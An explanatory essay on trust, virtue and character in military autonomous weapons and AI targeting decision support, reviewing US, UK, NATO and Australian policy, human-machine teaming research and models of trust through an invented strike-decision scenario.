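# Trust, Virtue and Character in Military Autonomous Systems and Decision Support

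## What do armed forces mean by trust, character and autonomy?

Armed forces use software to find targets, rank threats and recommend actions, and they have begun to field weapons that carry out some of those actions without further orders. Defence researchers study when personnel are willing to depend on these systems and when they would be right to do so. Philosophers and military ethicists ask whether the qualities that make a soldier worth depending on, such as courage or restraint, have any counterpart in a machine. Both groups use "trust", "character" and "autonomy" in narrower senses than the everyday ones, and they do not always mean the same thing by them.

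An invented case illustrates those senses. An officer is on night duty in a headquarters. Software that combines drone video, radar and radio intercepts has marked a truck outside a town as a rocket launcher, and it recommends a strike. The truck will be among the houses in two minutes, and the officer can accept or reject the recommendation. If she rejects it and the truck is a launcher, its rockets may kill soldiers she is responsible for, but if she accepts it and the truck is carrying a family, she will have killed civilians on the software's advice.

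### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on another agent or a system when being wrong would have bad consequences. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the software that justify depending on it, whether or not anyone does. If the software has distinguished launchers from lorries in nearly every trial, at night and on roads like this one, it is trustworthy for this task even if every officer in the brigade ignores it. Reliance is how the officer acts on the software's identification. She might accept it at once, spend ninety seconds on the video first, or reject it.

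Trust and reliance can differ. An officer who doubts the software may still accept its output because she has only two minutes to check it and her commander expects speed. Another may report on a questionnaire that she trusts the software completely, yet replay the video every time. The questionnaire records trust and the log of button presses records reliance, but neither shows whether the software deserved to be trusted or relied on.

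In their heavily cited review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting its real capabilities. They also warned that reliance is often a matter of degree. The officer who spends ninety seconds on the video is relying on the software to direct her attention, but not yet to identify what is there.

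Misuse often results from too much trust, and disuse from too little. An officer overtrusts the software if engineers tested it only in dry, open country and she accepts its recommendations in fog as readily as on a clear day. She undertrusts it if she rejects a recommendation on a clear night, despite the software's excellent record, only because it marked a milk lorry as a launcher last week. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) call this shortfall in trust a "trust gap" in *Trusted Partners*, a study of human-machine teams in the US military. A human-machine team consists of people and machines with interdependent tasks and a shared goal. Its members need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs in the current conditions. The outcome of one strike cannot show whether trust was calibrated, because an officer may trust the system to the right degree and still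 be unlucky.

Automation bias is a well-known form of excessive trust. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. If the officer accepts the software's output even though the video plainly shows a grain trailer, researchers call it an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a real launcher following the truck because the software has not marked it.

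### Which functions the machine performs

Defence organisations call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task, once started, without further human input. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British and allied policy, points out that this usage does not imply the rational reflection or the ability to ground one's actions in moral principles that autonomy suggests in people. Krause treats machine autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on at least three things: the command relationship between operator and machine, the types of decision that people hand over, and the system's maturity and reliability.

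It therefore helps to ask which functions a machine performs. Attacking a vehicle involves finding it, tracking it, identifying it, choosing it as a target, timing the shot and guiding the munition. A homing missile steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has picked out, so it is autonomous in guidance but not in choosing the target.

US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator chooses the targets. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the governing Department of Defense directive, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize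 selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The software in the opening case is a decision support system. It gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Removing one step, the officer's acceptance, would turn the software and the missile it directs into an autonomous weapon. If her silence counted as acceptance, the system would fall somewhere between the two. People in the field describe these arrangements by the human's place relative to a "loop" of decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the loop terms to the American categories.

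| Arrangement | Nearest US category | If the officer does nothing for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | There is no strike |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon strikes, though she could have stopped it |
| No human role after activation | Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon strikes, and she had no means of stopping it |

The US Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they can select and engage targets without the operator. It does not require a human in the loop. An earlier analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The department's directive requires that commanders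 and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

These categories do not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s and arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Altius, a newer drone from the US company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. The drone could be an autonomous weapon, but its users choose to run it as a semi-autonomous one.

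Sources disagree even about how autonomous fielded weapons are. Just Security relays Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia's V2U drone can select and engage targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy onboard a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but they later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is that the V2U's actual degree of autonomy is not publicly established.

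Software that directs many weapons at once is harder still to classify. The directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen may seem to be exempt. Bondar and Mande object that such a program can select targets exactly as the directive uses the term, and they want the definition to cover any software that does so. Their argument is strong when the program's choice goes straight to a weapon, but when an officer must accept the choice first, the argument's strength depends on how much her acceptance adds to the decision.

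The official vocabulary is recent. The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that could select and engage targets without further intervention "by a human operator". The reissue of January 2023 dropped the word "human", which changed little, since its glossary defines an operator as a person. The department has used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to be public yet.

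### Opacity

The officer could use her two minutes better if she could see why the software marked the truck, because she would then know what to check. Many machine-learning systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. Krause notes that in the extreme case even a system's designers cannot explain why it arrived at a particular result. The screen shows the word "launcher" and perhaps a confidence figure, but not whether the result rests on the shape of the chassis, the heat of the engine, or merely the fact that most trucks on that road last month were launchers.

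According to Konaev and colleagues, deep learning in 2021 was generally more accurate than methods that come with their own explanations, such as decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests), but harder to explain. They were unsure whether opacity raises or lowers trust. Studies of older automation found that operators became more likely to accept a machine's solution without question as the factors behind it became harder to disentangle. But people may also be wary of what they do not understand.

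In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine's complexity makes it impractical to understand completely. The officer has to rely on trust because she cannot inspect the machine's reasoning. This also makes the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon smaller. If she can neither see the grounds for a recommendation nor check it in time, she is still in the loop, but her acceptance may add very little to a choice the machine has in effect already made.

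### Virtue, character and practical wisdom

A commander choosing an officer for that post would want to know what kind of person she is, as well as how well she reads drone video. Virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that goes back to Aristotle, starts from that question of character. A British training guide, *What is Virtue Ethics and why is it important?*, introduces the tradition to teams that build AI for the Ministry of Defence.

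A virtue is a stable and admirable disposition to notice what matters in a situation and respond well. Aristotle held that people acquire virtues through habitual practice, and that each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between recklessness and cowardice. Character is the whole set of an agent's stable dispositions, good and bad. Colleagues can recognize a stable disposition only by watching someone on many occasions, because an officer who rejects one strike may be restrained, or may be tired or frightened.

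People usually list the military virtues as courage, loyalty, discipline, integrity and restraint. All five apply to the decision about the truck. The officer needs moral courage to reject a recommendation that her commander would like her to accept. Loyalty draws her towards the soldiers within range of the rockets. If she never looked at the video, integrity means admitting that afterwards. Restraint keeps her from striking merely because the rules permit it.

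The Royal Navy's six values are commitment, courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity and loyalty. The guide summarises discipline as both self-control and obedience to lawful orders, which may conflict when an officer is under pressure to strike. Restraint is not listed by name, and self-control is the closest equivalent.

In the opening case, loyalty favours the strike and restraint counts against it, and she cannot rank the two by consulting a list of virtues. Ranking them takes practical wisdom, the capacity to judge what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. The law of armed conflict, the international law that limits how war is fought, may rule out some of her options but will often leave her more than one.

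### Competence without character

Soldiers trust one another for both competence and character. A gunner wants the officer to be able to tell a launcher from a lorry and to care which it is. He can judge from her record how well she will handle situations like those she has already faced, but her character is his best guide to how she will act in situations nobody rehearsed. Mission command, in which a superior states the aim and trusts subordinates to choose the means, would make little sense without some confidence in their character.

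Armed forces have mostly judged machines on performance alone. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, the Department of Defense requires senior officials to verify its "performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". They must also confirm that trained people can exercise judgment over it, that it has passed a legal review, and that any AI in it is consistent with the department's ethical principles. Under those principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These terms sound closer to the language of character, but "responsible" refers to the department's personnel, and the other four concern matters such as unintended bias, documentation, testing and the ability to switch a system off.

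Konaev and colleagues found that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly, and that most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness. That phrase confuses trust with trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system trustworthy, but the person using it still has to come to trust it. Konaev and colleagues doubt that engineering alone will lead personnel to trust machines in the way they now trust fellow soldiers. Even so, they define trust in a machine as confidence in its conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks, which leaves out character.

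Most equipment does not need character traits such as loyalty. The character of the people behind it can still matter, since trust in a system, as Krause notes, depends partly on trust in whoever made and issued it. Strike software is a harder case because its recommendations reflect priorities as well as facts. Two programs could score the same on a test of identifying launchers but differ in how close to houses a truck may come before they stop recommending a strike. If two officers differed in that way, their colleagues would say that one had more restraint. People disagree about whether software could ever have restraint, or only the people who set its threshold. *What is Virtue Ethics and why is it important?* suggests that a program trained to match virtuous outcomes may only be simulating virtue, and leaves open whether that would matter if it did the right thing.

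## What does military doctrine ask of machines that take part in decisions?

Armies worked out how far a commander should depend on a subordinate's judgment long before anyone wrote rules for machines. Mission command, which leaves the choice of means to subordinates, grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice and now underlies US, British and Australian doctrine. Armies use it because plans go wrong, radios fail, and a lieutenant at a bridge can see things that her colonel cannot. The US Army's 2019 manual *Mission Command* lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders (orders that state the result wanted rather than the method), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can safely stop giving detailed instructions when these conditions are met, so they also make a reasonable test of a machine subordinate.

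### Mission command with a machine subordinate

Competence is the military virtue that transfers most easily from people to machines. Engineers can put target-recognition software through more trials in a week than a lieutenant will face in a career, and they can count its errors. But a commander may struggle to infer from those trials how the software will perform in new conditions. A lieutenant who reads terrain well in Wales will probably read it well in Norway, whereas software that performs very well in dry country may fail in fog. An update can also change the software after the trials, and the commander may never hear about it.

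Trust between a commander and a machine cannot be mutual, because only the commander can be willing to depend on the other. This matters less than it may seem, since subordinates need to trust their commander largely because taking initiative is dangerous for them. A lieutenant who departs from her orders wants to know that her colonel will stand by her if she acted sensibly and it went badly. Software doesn't need that assurance because it has no career to lose. But the commander also loses one of her reasons for confidence, since fear of disgrace and loyalty to comrades give a lieutenant reasons to be careful that a program lacks.

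Shared understanding and clear intent are harder to achieve with machines. Suppose the colonel orders the lieutenant to keep rocket launchers away from the bridge until the engineers have crossed. If the engineers cross early, she knows that a nearby launcher matters less, and she may decide that a shot close to houses is no longer worth the risk. Software tasked with finding launchers will keep recommending strikes, because nobody included the order's purpose in its task. Newer systems may narrow this difference. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents propose courses of action to commanders and carry out plans of several steps. Such a system could take an order in ordinary language that includes its purpose. Restating the order fluently would not show that the system can draw the right conclusions from that purpose when events depart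 from the plan, so a commander would still need evidence that it can.

Disciplined initiative is the duty to act within the commander's intent when orders no longer fit the situation. Existing rules give little guidance on initiative in a machine, as a hypothetical case from Just Security shows. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A commander would expect a human platoon leader to reconsider, and to attack individual tanks only if he could still identify them as part of the original formation. It is unclear whether the drones may do the same, because US rules let a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" but do not settle whether a scattered group still counts as that group. If the drones then attack something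 unlawfully, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

Mission command also requires commanders to accept risk, which they share with the people they send. A court martial can try a lieutenant who abuses her freedom of action, but not a drone, so people must bear all of the responsibility.

Recent US policy favours control over initiative. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version of the autonomous weapons directive, requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability means the ability to monitor the system and correct it. AI must also respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a "succession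 of individuals", a definition that excludes machines.

Steerability is hard to reconcile with character. A person with a stable disposition keeps it when someone pushes her towards different objectives, and an officer's integrity is valuable to her commander partly because he cannot switch it off. Developers could steer a machine towards restraint, but the restraint would last only as long as the people controlling the machine wanted it to.

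### Which texts bind, and what they require

Armed forces have written much about military AI in the past decade, and the texts differ in binding force as much as in content. A directive binds the organisation whose leaders issued it. Principles and guidance state what an organisation wants of its people, often without a procedure to follow or any consequence for ignoring them. Research reports bind nobody, even when a defence ministry publishes them.

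The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is binding. So is Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 to turn its five ethical principles of 2022 into more detailed instructions. The five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020 are official policy but very general.

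NATO members agreed on six principles for the use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They kept all six when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. The principles are a political commitment, which each government carries out under its own rules. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU states, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper that advises governments but does not bind them.

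Australia's best-known framework, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), is a research report on the results of a workshop. The report states on its first page that these results are not an official position of the Australian defence department.

| Text | Force | Human judgment | Testing | Who is accountable | Trust or character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding, for weapon systems | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | Realistic trials and senior review before an autonomous weapon enters service | Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon | Reliability, but not character |
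| US AI ethical principles | Official policy, for all the department's AI | Appropriate judgment and care | Testing throughout the system's life | Department personnel | A follow-up memorandum adds "warfighter trust" |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding, for all the ministry's AI | Whatever suits the context | Assurance from auditable evidence | People according to their role, with a senior officer overseeing the process | Dependability, but not character |
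| Australian method | Research report | A matter for each project to explain | One of twenty topics | A question for each project to answer | Trust is one of five facets |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Appropriate judgment and care | Testing throughout the system's life | Humans, with clear responsibility | Neither is a principle |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Advice | No rule | No rule | No rule | Trustworthiness is its subject |

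Character does not appear in the American, British or NATO lists of principles, or among the twenty Australian topics. In this field, virtues are still expected of the people who use machines rather than of the machines. Trust does appear, but it usually means trustworthiness.

### The American rules in practice

When the Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added ethical principles for weapons programmes, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process. The experts and advocates it interviewed thought these changes placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The new version turned a vague review into a procedure that a programme could complete, which may have made such weapons easier to develop as well as to scrutinize.

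The department did not define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate over each missile, and at sea there may be no civilians close enough to give them a reason to. But a standard that adjusts to every circumstance is also hard to breach. An officer who accepts a recommendation after two minutes has exercised some judgment, and her superiors cannot tell from the phrase whether it was enough.

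The overdue revision of the directive could define the phrase, and Congress may also act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. If Congress enacted the provision, the department could no longer drop the principle simply by reissuing a directive.

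The US ethical principles apply more broadly than the directive, covering all the department's AI, including programs used at a headquarters. In 2021 the department's leaders issued a memorandum with six tenets for carrying out the principles. The "warfighter trust" tenet calls for training, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback. It comes closer to calibrated trust than the principles do, because an officer could learn from monitoring and feedback when her software has begun to perform worse.

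The tenets are not compulsory, however. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the subject for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she describes the text as a memo and "not a department instruction". Her team surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

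Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of these shortcomings. Ten is also a small sample, given that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The survey therefore cannot show how common the shortcomings are. It does show that a project can proceed despite them, as one would expect when the guidance is not mandatory.

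The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI has struggled, even as the department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. According to an audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and by April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan. The working council that brings the services together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

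Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortage of staff could make it harder to teach the force about AI. He thinks service members need to recognize when not to delegate a decision to a machine. Under mission command, commanders must similarly know which tasks each subordinate can do unsupervised.

### The British rules in practice

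Britain has made more of its policy binding. JSP 936 also applies more widely than the American directive. It covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, including a program that ranks targets as well as the missile that hits them. The ministry's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published eleven months after JSP 936, lists 17 organisations that have nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. These officers submit annual statements of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

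Their job is to make sure that somebody has checked the software an officer uses when judging a strike, and that there is a way to report concerns about it. The officer would probably never meet one of them. They do not test, certify or deploy AI systems, and they may delegate much of the work to specialists. Managers closer to each system handle most of the risks and refer the serious ones upwards.

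The ministry's equivalent of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase sounds equally vague, but the ministry gives some help in applying it. The human is accountable, and the involvement a person needs depends on her legal obligations in developing, assuring or using the system. We can then ask what the officer must know about the truck to meet her duties under the law of armed conflict, and whether she can learn it in two minutes. If she cannot, her involvement is inadequate for the context, even though she presses the button.

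In October 2025 the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. Officials reported gaps in skills and data management. These findings rely on the organisations' own statements, so they lack the independence of GAO's audit. The more negative American findings may be due more to stricter scrutiny than to a worse record. The ministry expects to revise JSP 936 as the technology changes.

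### The Australian method

The Canberra workshop behind the Australian method took place from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants typed ethical propositions about military AI into an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. The evidence ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia articles. Devitt and colleagues then sorted the results into five facets and twenty topics.

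| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the AI? | Education; command |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Effectiveness; integration; transparency; human factors; scope; confidence; resilience |
| Trust | How can people trust it? | Sovereign capability; safety; supply chain; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; authority pathway; data subjects |
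| Law | How can forces use it lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender; de-escalation |
| Traceability | How do they record its actions? | Explainability; accountability |

The seven topics under trust show how differently engineers and soldiers use the word. Safety and testing concern the machine, while sovereign capability and supply chain concern whoever builds and maintains it. None covers situations that nobody foresaw, in which soldiers rely on one another's character.

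Devitt and colleagues offer questions instead of principles because workshop participants had noticed that existing ethical principles for AI could conflict with one another, and that a project team cannot do much with a principle unless it comes with a method. The report therefore supplies three tools. A checklist takes a team through the military context, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators, and the choice of framework, experts and tests. A risk matrix records each ethical risk and what the team plans to do about it. The third tool, a formal Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger programmes with ethical risk above a set threshold. The contractor must write one only if the defence department requires it in the contract.

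A workshop like this shows which questions a varied and well-informed group thought worth asking in 2019, but not whether teams that ask them build better systems. The organisers seeded the platform with their own propositions, some adapted from an engineering body's ethical guidelines, and these may have shaped what participants discussed. Devitt also owned the platform, and the report lists this as a possible conflict of interest.

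### One operator and seventeen vehicles

The first formal trial of the method was a paper exercise. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied it to an imagined command system that lets one person manage many uncrewed vehicles at once. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system built jointly by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise called Autonomous Warrior, a single operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. One vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so Gaetjens and colleagues calculate that one operator could replace 68 people or more. This is an estimate of the labour the system might save, and it doesn't measure how well one person can judge 17 situations.

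The operator begins by calling a "play", a term from American football for a short command that assigns roles the team has already learned. She might call "search an area", and the system proposes a vehicle and a plan. Another module can compare the plan with operational policies, though in the 2018 exercise these covered only airspace and conflicting routes. A third module briefs her and explains recommendations when she asks. Before she can release a weapon, an "authority pathway" based on the law of armed conflict takes her through nine required steps.

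This arrangement uses about half of mission command. The machine is free to choose the means, meaning which vehicle goes and how. But a play specifies a task without the intent behind it, so only the operator knows the reason for the search. If that reason no longer applies, she has to notice and call the vehicle back. The nine steps are a stronger safeguard than a single "accept" button if she has time to consider each one, but with sixteen other vehicles to watch, she may well start to click through them.

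Gaetjens and colleagues worked through all twenty topics. Where they found a serious risk, they wrote a hypothetical scenario to explore it, and they ended up with seven, on matters such as conflicting information, flawed data and the transfer of tactical control. They identified three gaps in Australian defence policy:

- **Accountability.** The department lacked a framework for decisions that people make with AI or that AI makes by itself. The gap is all the wider in a system like Allied IMPACT, whose operator may be directing another country's vehicles.
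- **Education and training.** Operators, commanders and developers all needed more of it. An operator cannot calibrate her trust in a recommendation if nobody has taught her where the system tends to fail.
- **Data.** The department needed rules for how it collects, transforms, stores and uses the data on which AI depends.

Gaetjens and colleagues also advise developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm is not always the best aid to a decision-maker. A less efficient one may be preferable if it is more consistent with normative decision-making, roughly the way people ought to decide. For example, a planner that sends a drone on an odd but optimal route may leave the operator unable to tell whether the plan is clever or faulty. She could check a slightly slower route that follows the reasoning she was trained to use. The system gives up some performance so that the operator has better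 grounds to trust and rely on it. Gaetjens and colleagues therefore call for research into what information people need to make good judgments and how a system can convey it quickly.

Gaetjens and colleagues had only three months and the equivalent of one full-time worker for their study. They relied on documents, a demonstration and interviews with six experts, two of whom co-wrote the study. The findings are best read as careful predictions about where such a system would cause trouble. The accountability gap is the most convincing finding, because it depends on what Australian policy contained at the time rather than on how operators would behave.

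### Where decision support falls outside the rules

Rules for autonomous weapons focus on who selects the target at the moment of attack, and much less on software that shapes the selection beforehand. If the program that marked the truck is exempt from Directive 3000.09, nobody has to take it through the flowchart or submit it to senior officials, as they would have to if it could fire without the officer's acceptance.

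International talks have taken a similar approach. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and were due to consider the next steps at a UN conference in Geneva that November. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon much as the US directive does, and notes that a system that uses AI only to analyse intelligence does not necessarily qualify. A treaty on those terms could exclude most decision support.

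A recent attack suggests that people and machines can share the selection of a target, each acting at a different moment. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A *New York Times* investigation, as summarized by Outlook India, found that people had directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software had then picked out a specific object, probably the propane tanks. The order is reversed in the case of the truck, where the machine picks the object and the human then approves the attack. Although person and machine share the selection in both cases, the usual definitions would class the drone as autonomous and the headquarters program as mere advice.

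The law of armed conflict, the officer's rules of engagement and the department's ethical principles apply whatever her software advises. So does targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, which the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the new text warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also keeps commanders responsible for the effects of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

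But the same doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Its drafters call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that people make with AI's help, but do not provide any. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether or how it defines over-reliance. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes the department's practice, not a rule.

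Decision support needs no rules of its own if a responsible person makes every decision and can assess the advice she is given. If she cannot assess it, she takes the blame for a choice she did little to make. The three gaps that Gaetjens and colleagues found in Australian policy largely concern what a person needs before it is fair to hold her accountable.

The White House could fill some of this gap with a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems generally, which its June 2026 memorandum ordered. But that memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum whose accompanying framework had set minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI in national security, whether or not a weapon was involved. The 2026 memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but that passage does not mention the choice of targets.

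Any rule for decision support would have to be selective, because the department's 378 uses of AI presumably include many that nobody would want to review as weapons. A sensible test would be how directly a recommendation leads to the use of force, and how much time and information the person has to reject it. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the US ethical principles set a minimum for that time or information.

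## What would make a machine worthy of trust?

When the officer cannot check a recommendation in time, she needs another reason to rely on the software, and researchers disagree about which reasons are good. Most of their models began as explanations of why people trust one another.

A variant of the opening case makes the models easier to compare. Suppose the officer's software is a targeting aid that reliably finds rocket launchers and other military vehicles, day and night, and recommends a strike on each one, but does not account for nearby civilians. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses much the same example to argue that "Can I trust this system?" is several questions.

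### Four models of trust

The most influential model of trust comes from research on organisations. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. They named three grounds for it: ability, which is skill at the task; benevolence, which is goodwill towards the person who trusts; and integrity, which is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Most psychological research on trust in AI still draws on this model, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026).

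Greenberg and Marble (2023) explain in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* that trust based on ability should rise and fall with performance, whereas poor performance alone does little harm to trust based on benevolence or integrity. For example, a platoon may keep trusting a lieutenant who misreads a map if its members are sure she would never waste their lives.

Lee and See proposed three grounds for trust that suit automation better: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how well. Process is how it works and whether that method fits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for. A user who trusts a machine because of its purpose believes that it does what the designers intended, and she agrees with those intentions. She doesn't have to believe the machine has any goodwill, because the intentions belong to the designers.

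Devitt, the Australian method's lead author, had earlier proposed a model of trust in autonomous systems with two components, competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). She borrowed it from management research, which deals with trust in organisations as well as in individuals. Studies she cites suggest that people judge competence task by task but carry a judgment of integrity over from one part of a relationship to another, and that one lapse of integrity can end trust when one blunder would not. People may be less forgiving of blunders by machines. Devitt's example is an image classifier that mistook wavy lines for a starfish, an error absurd enough to end a user's trust in it despite a good record.

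Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the other two make up moral trust. A capable machine can do the task, and a reliable one can be expected to do it every time and in varied conditions. People mostly apply performance trust to machines and both kinds to one another. But Everett and colleagues' review reports that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they regard such weapons as less moral than human soldiers.

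### Trust in everything around the machine

All four models concern one party's trust in another. An officer at a headquarters also depends on the people who supplied the data, chose the software and decided that it was fit for this war. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides trust in AI-supported command into five "trust points" to cover this wider dependence. It defines trust as expectations about how the AI will perform, without assuming that the AI has motives.

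Deployment trust is trust in the decision to use AI for a given purpose, and society, the organisation and the individual user must all have it. Data trust concerns the inputs, which an enemy may try to corrupt or swamp with irrelevant material. Process trust concerns how the system processes those inputs, and the work people do to supply them and handle the results. Output trust concerns the results themselves, and is easier to earn when they can be checked, as the position of a friendly unit can, than when they are inferences about an enemy's intentions. The last trust point is the organisational ecosystem, meaning the headquarters, command structure and safeguards within which people use the AI.

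This account includes people whom the other models leave out. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) similarly distinguishes the trust of personnel, who must be willing to use the technology, from the trust of the public and allies. An officer may be satisfied with her targeting aid while an ally refuses to act on its recommendations.

But Balis and O'Neill's fifth trust point combines safeguards in the headquarters with the trust that an organisation needs before it will reorganise itself to get the most from AI, for example by making its headquarters smaller and flatter. The safeguards are a reason to trust the system, because they make it more likely that someone will catch an error. The organisation's trust may be necessary for adopting AI successfully, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the AI's output. The paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that helps armed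 forces develop and deploy new technology, and its main concern is how to adopt AI well.

### Scoring the targeting aid

| Model | Where the aid does well | Where it fails or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Ability; arguably benevolence towards the officer | Integrity, if her principles include sparing civilians |
| Lee and See | Performance in finding vehicles | Process, since the method omits civilians; purpose, unless the designers meant it only to find vehicles |
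| Devitt | Competence | Motives and character; honesty, if nobody told the officer about the gap |
| Malle and Ullman | Reliable and capable | Ethical; sincere, if the screen conceals the gap |
| The five trust points | Data, and output on where vehicles are | Deployment near civilians; process; ecosystem, unless someone else looks for civilians |

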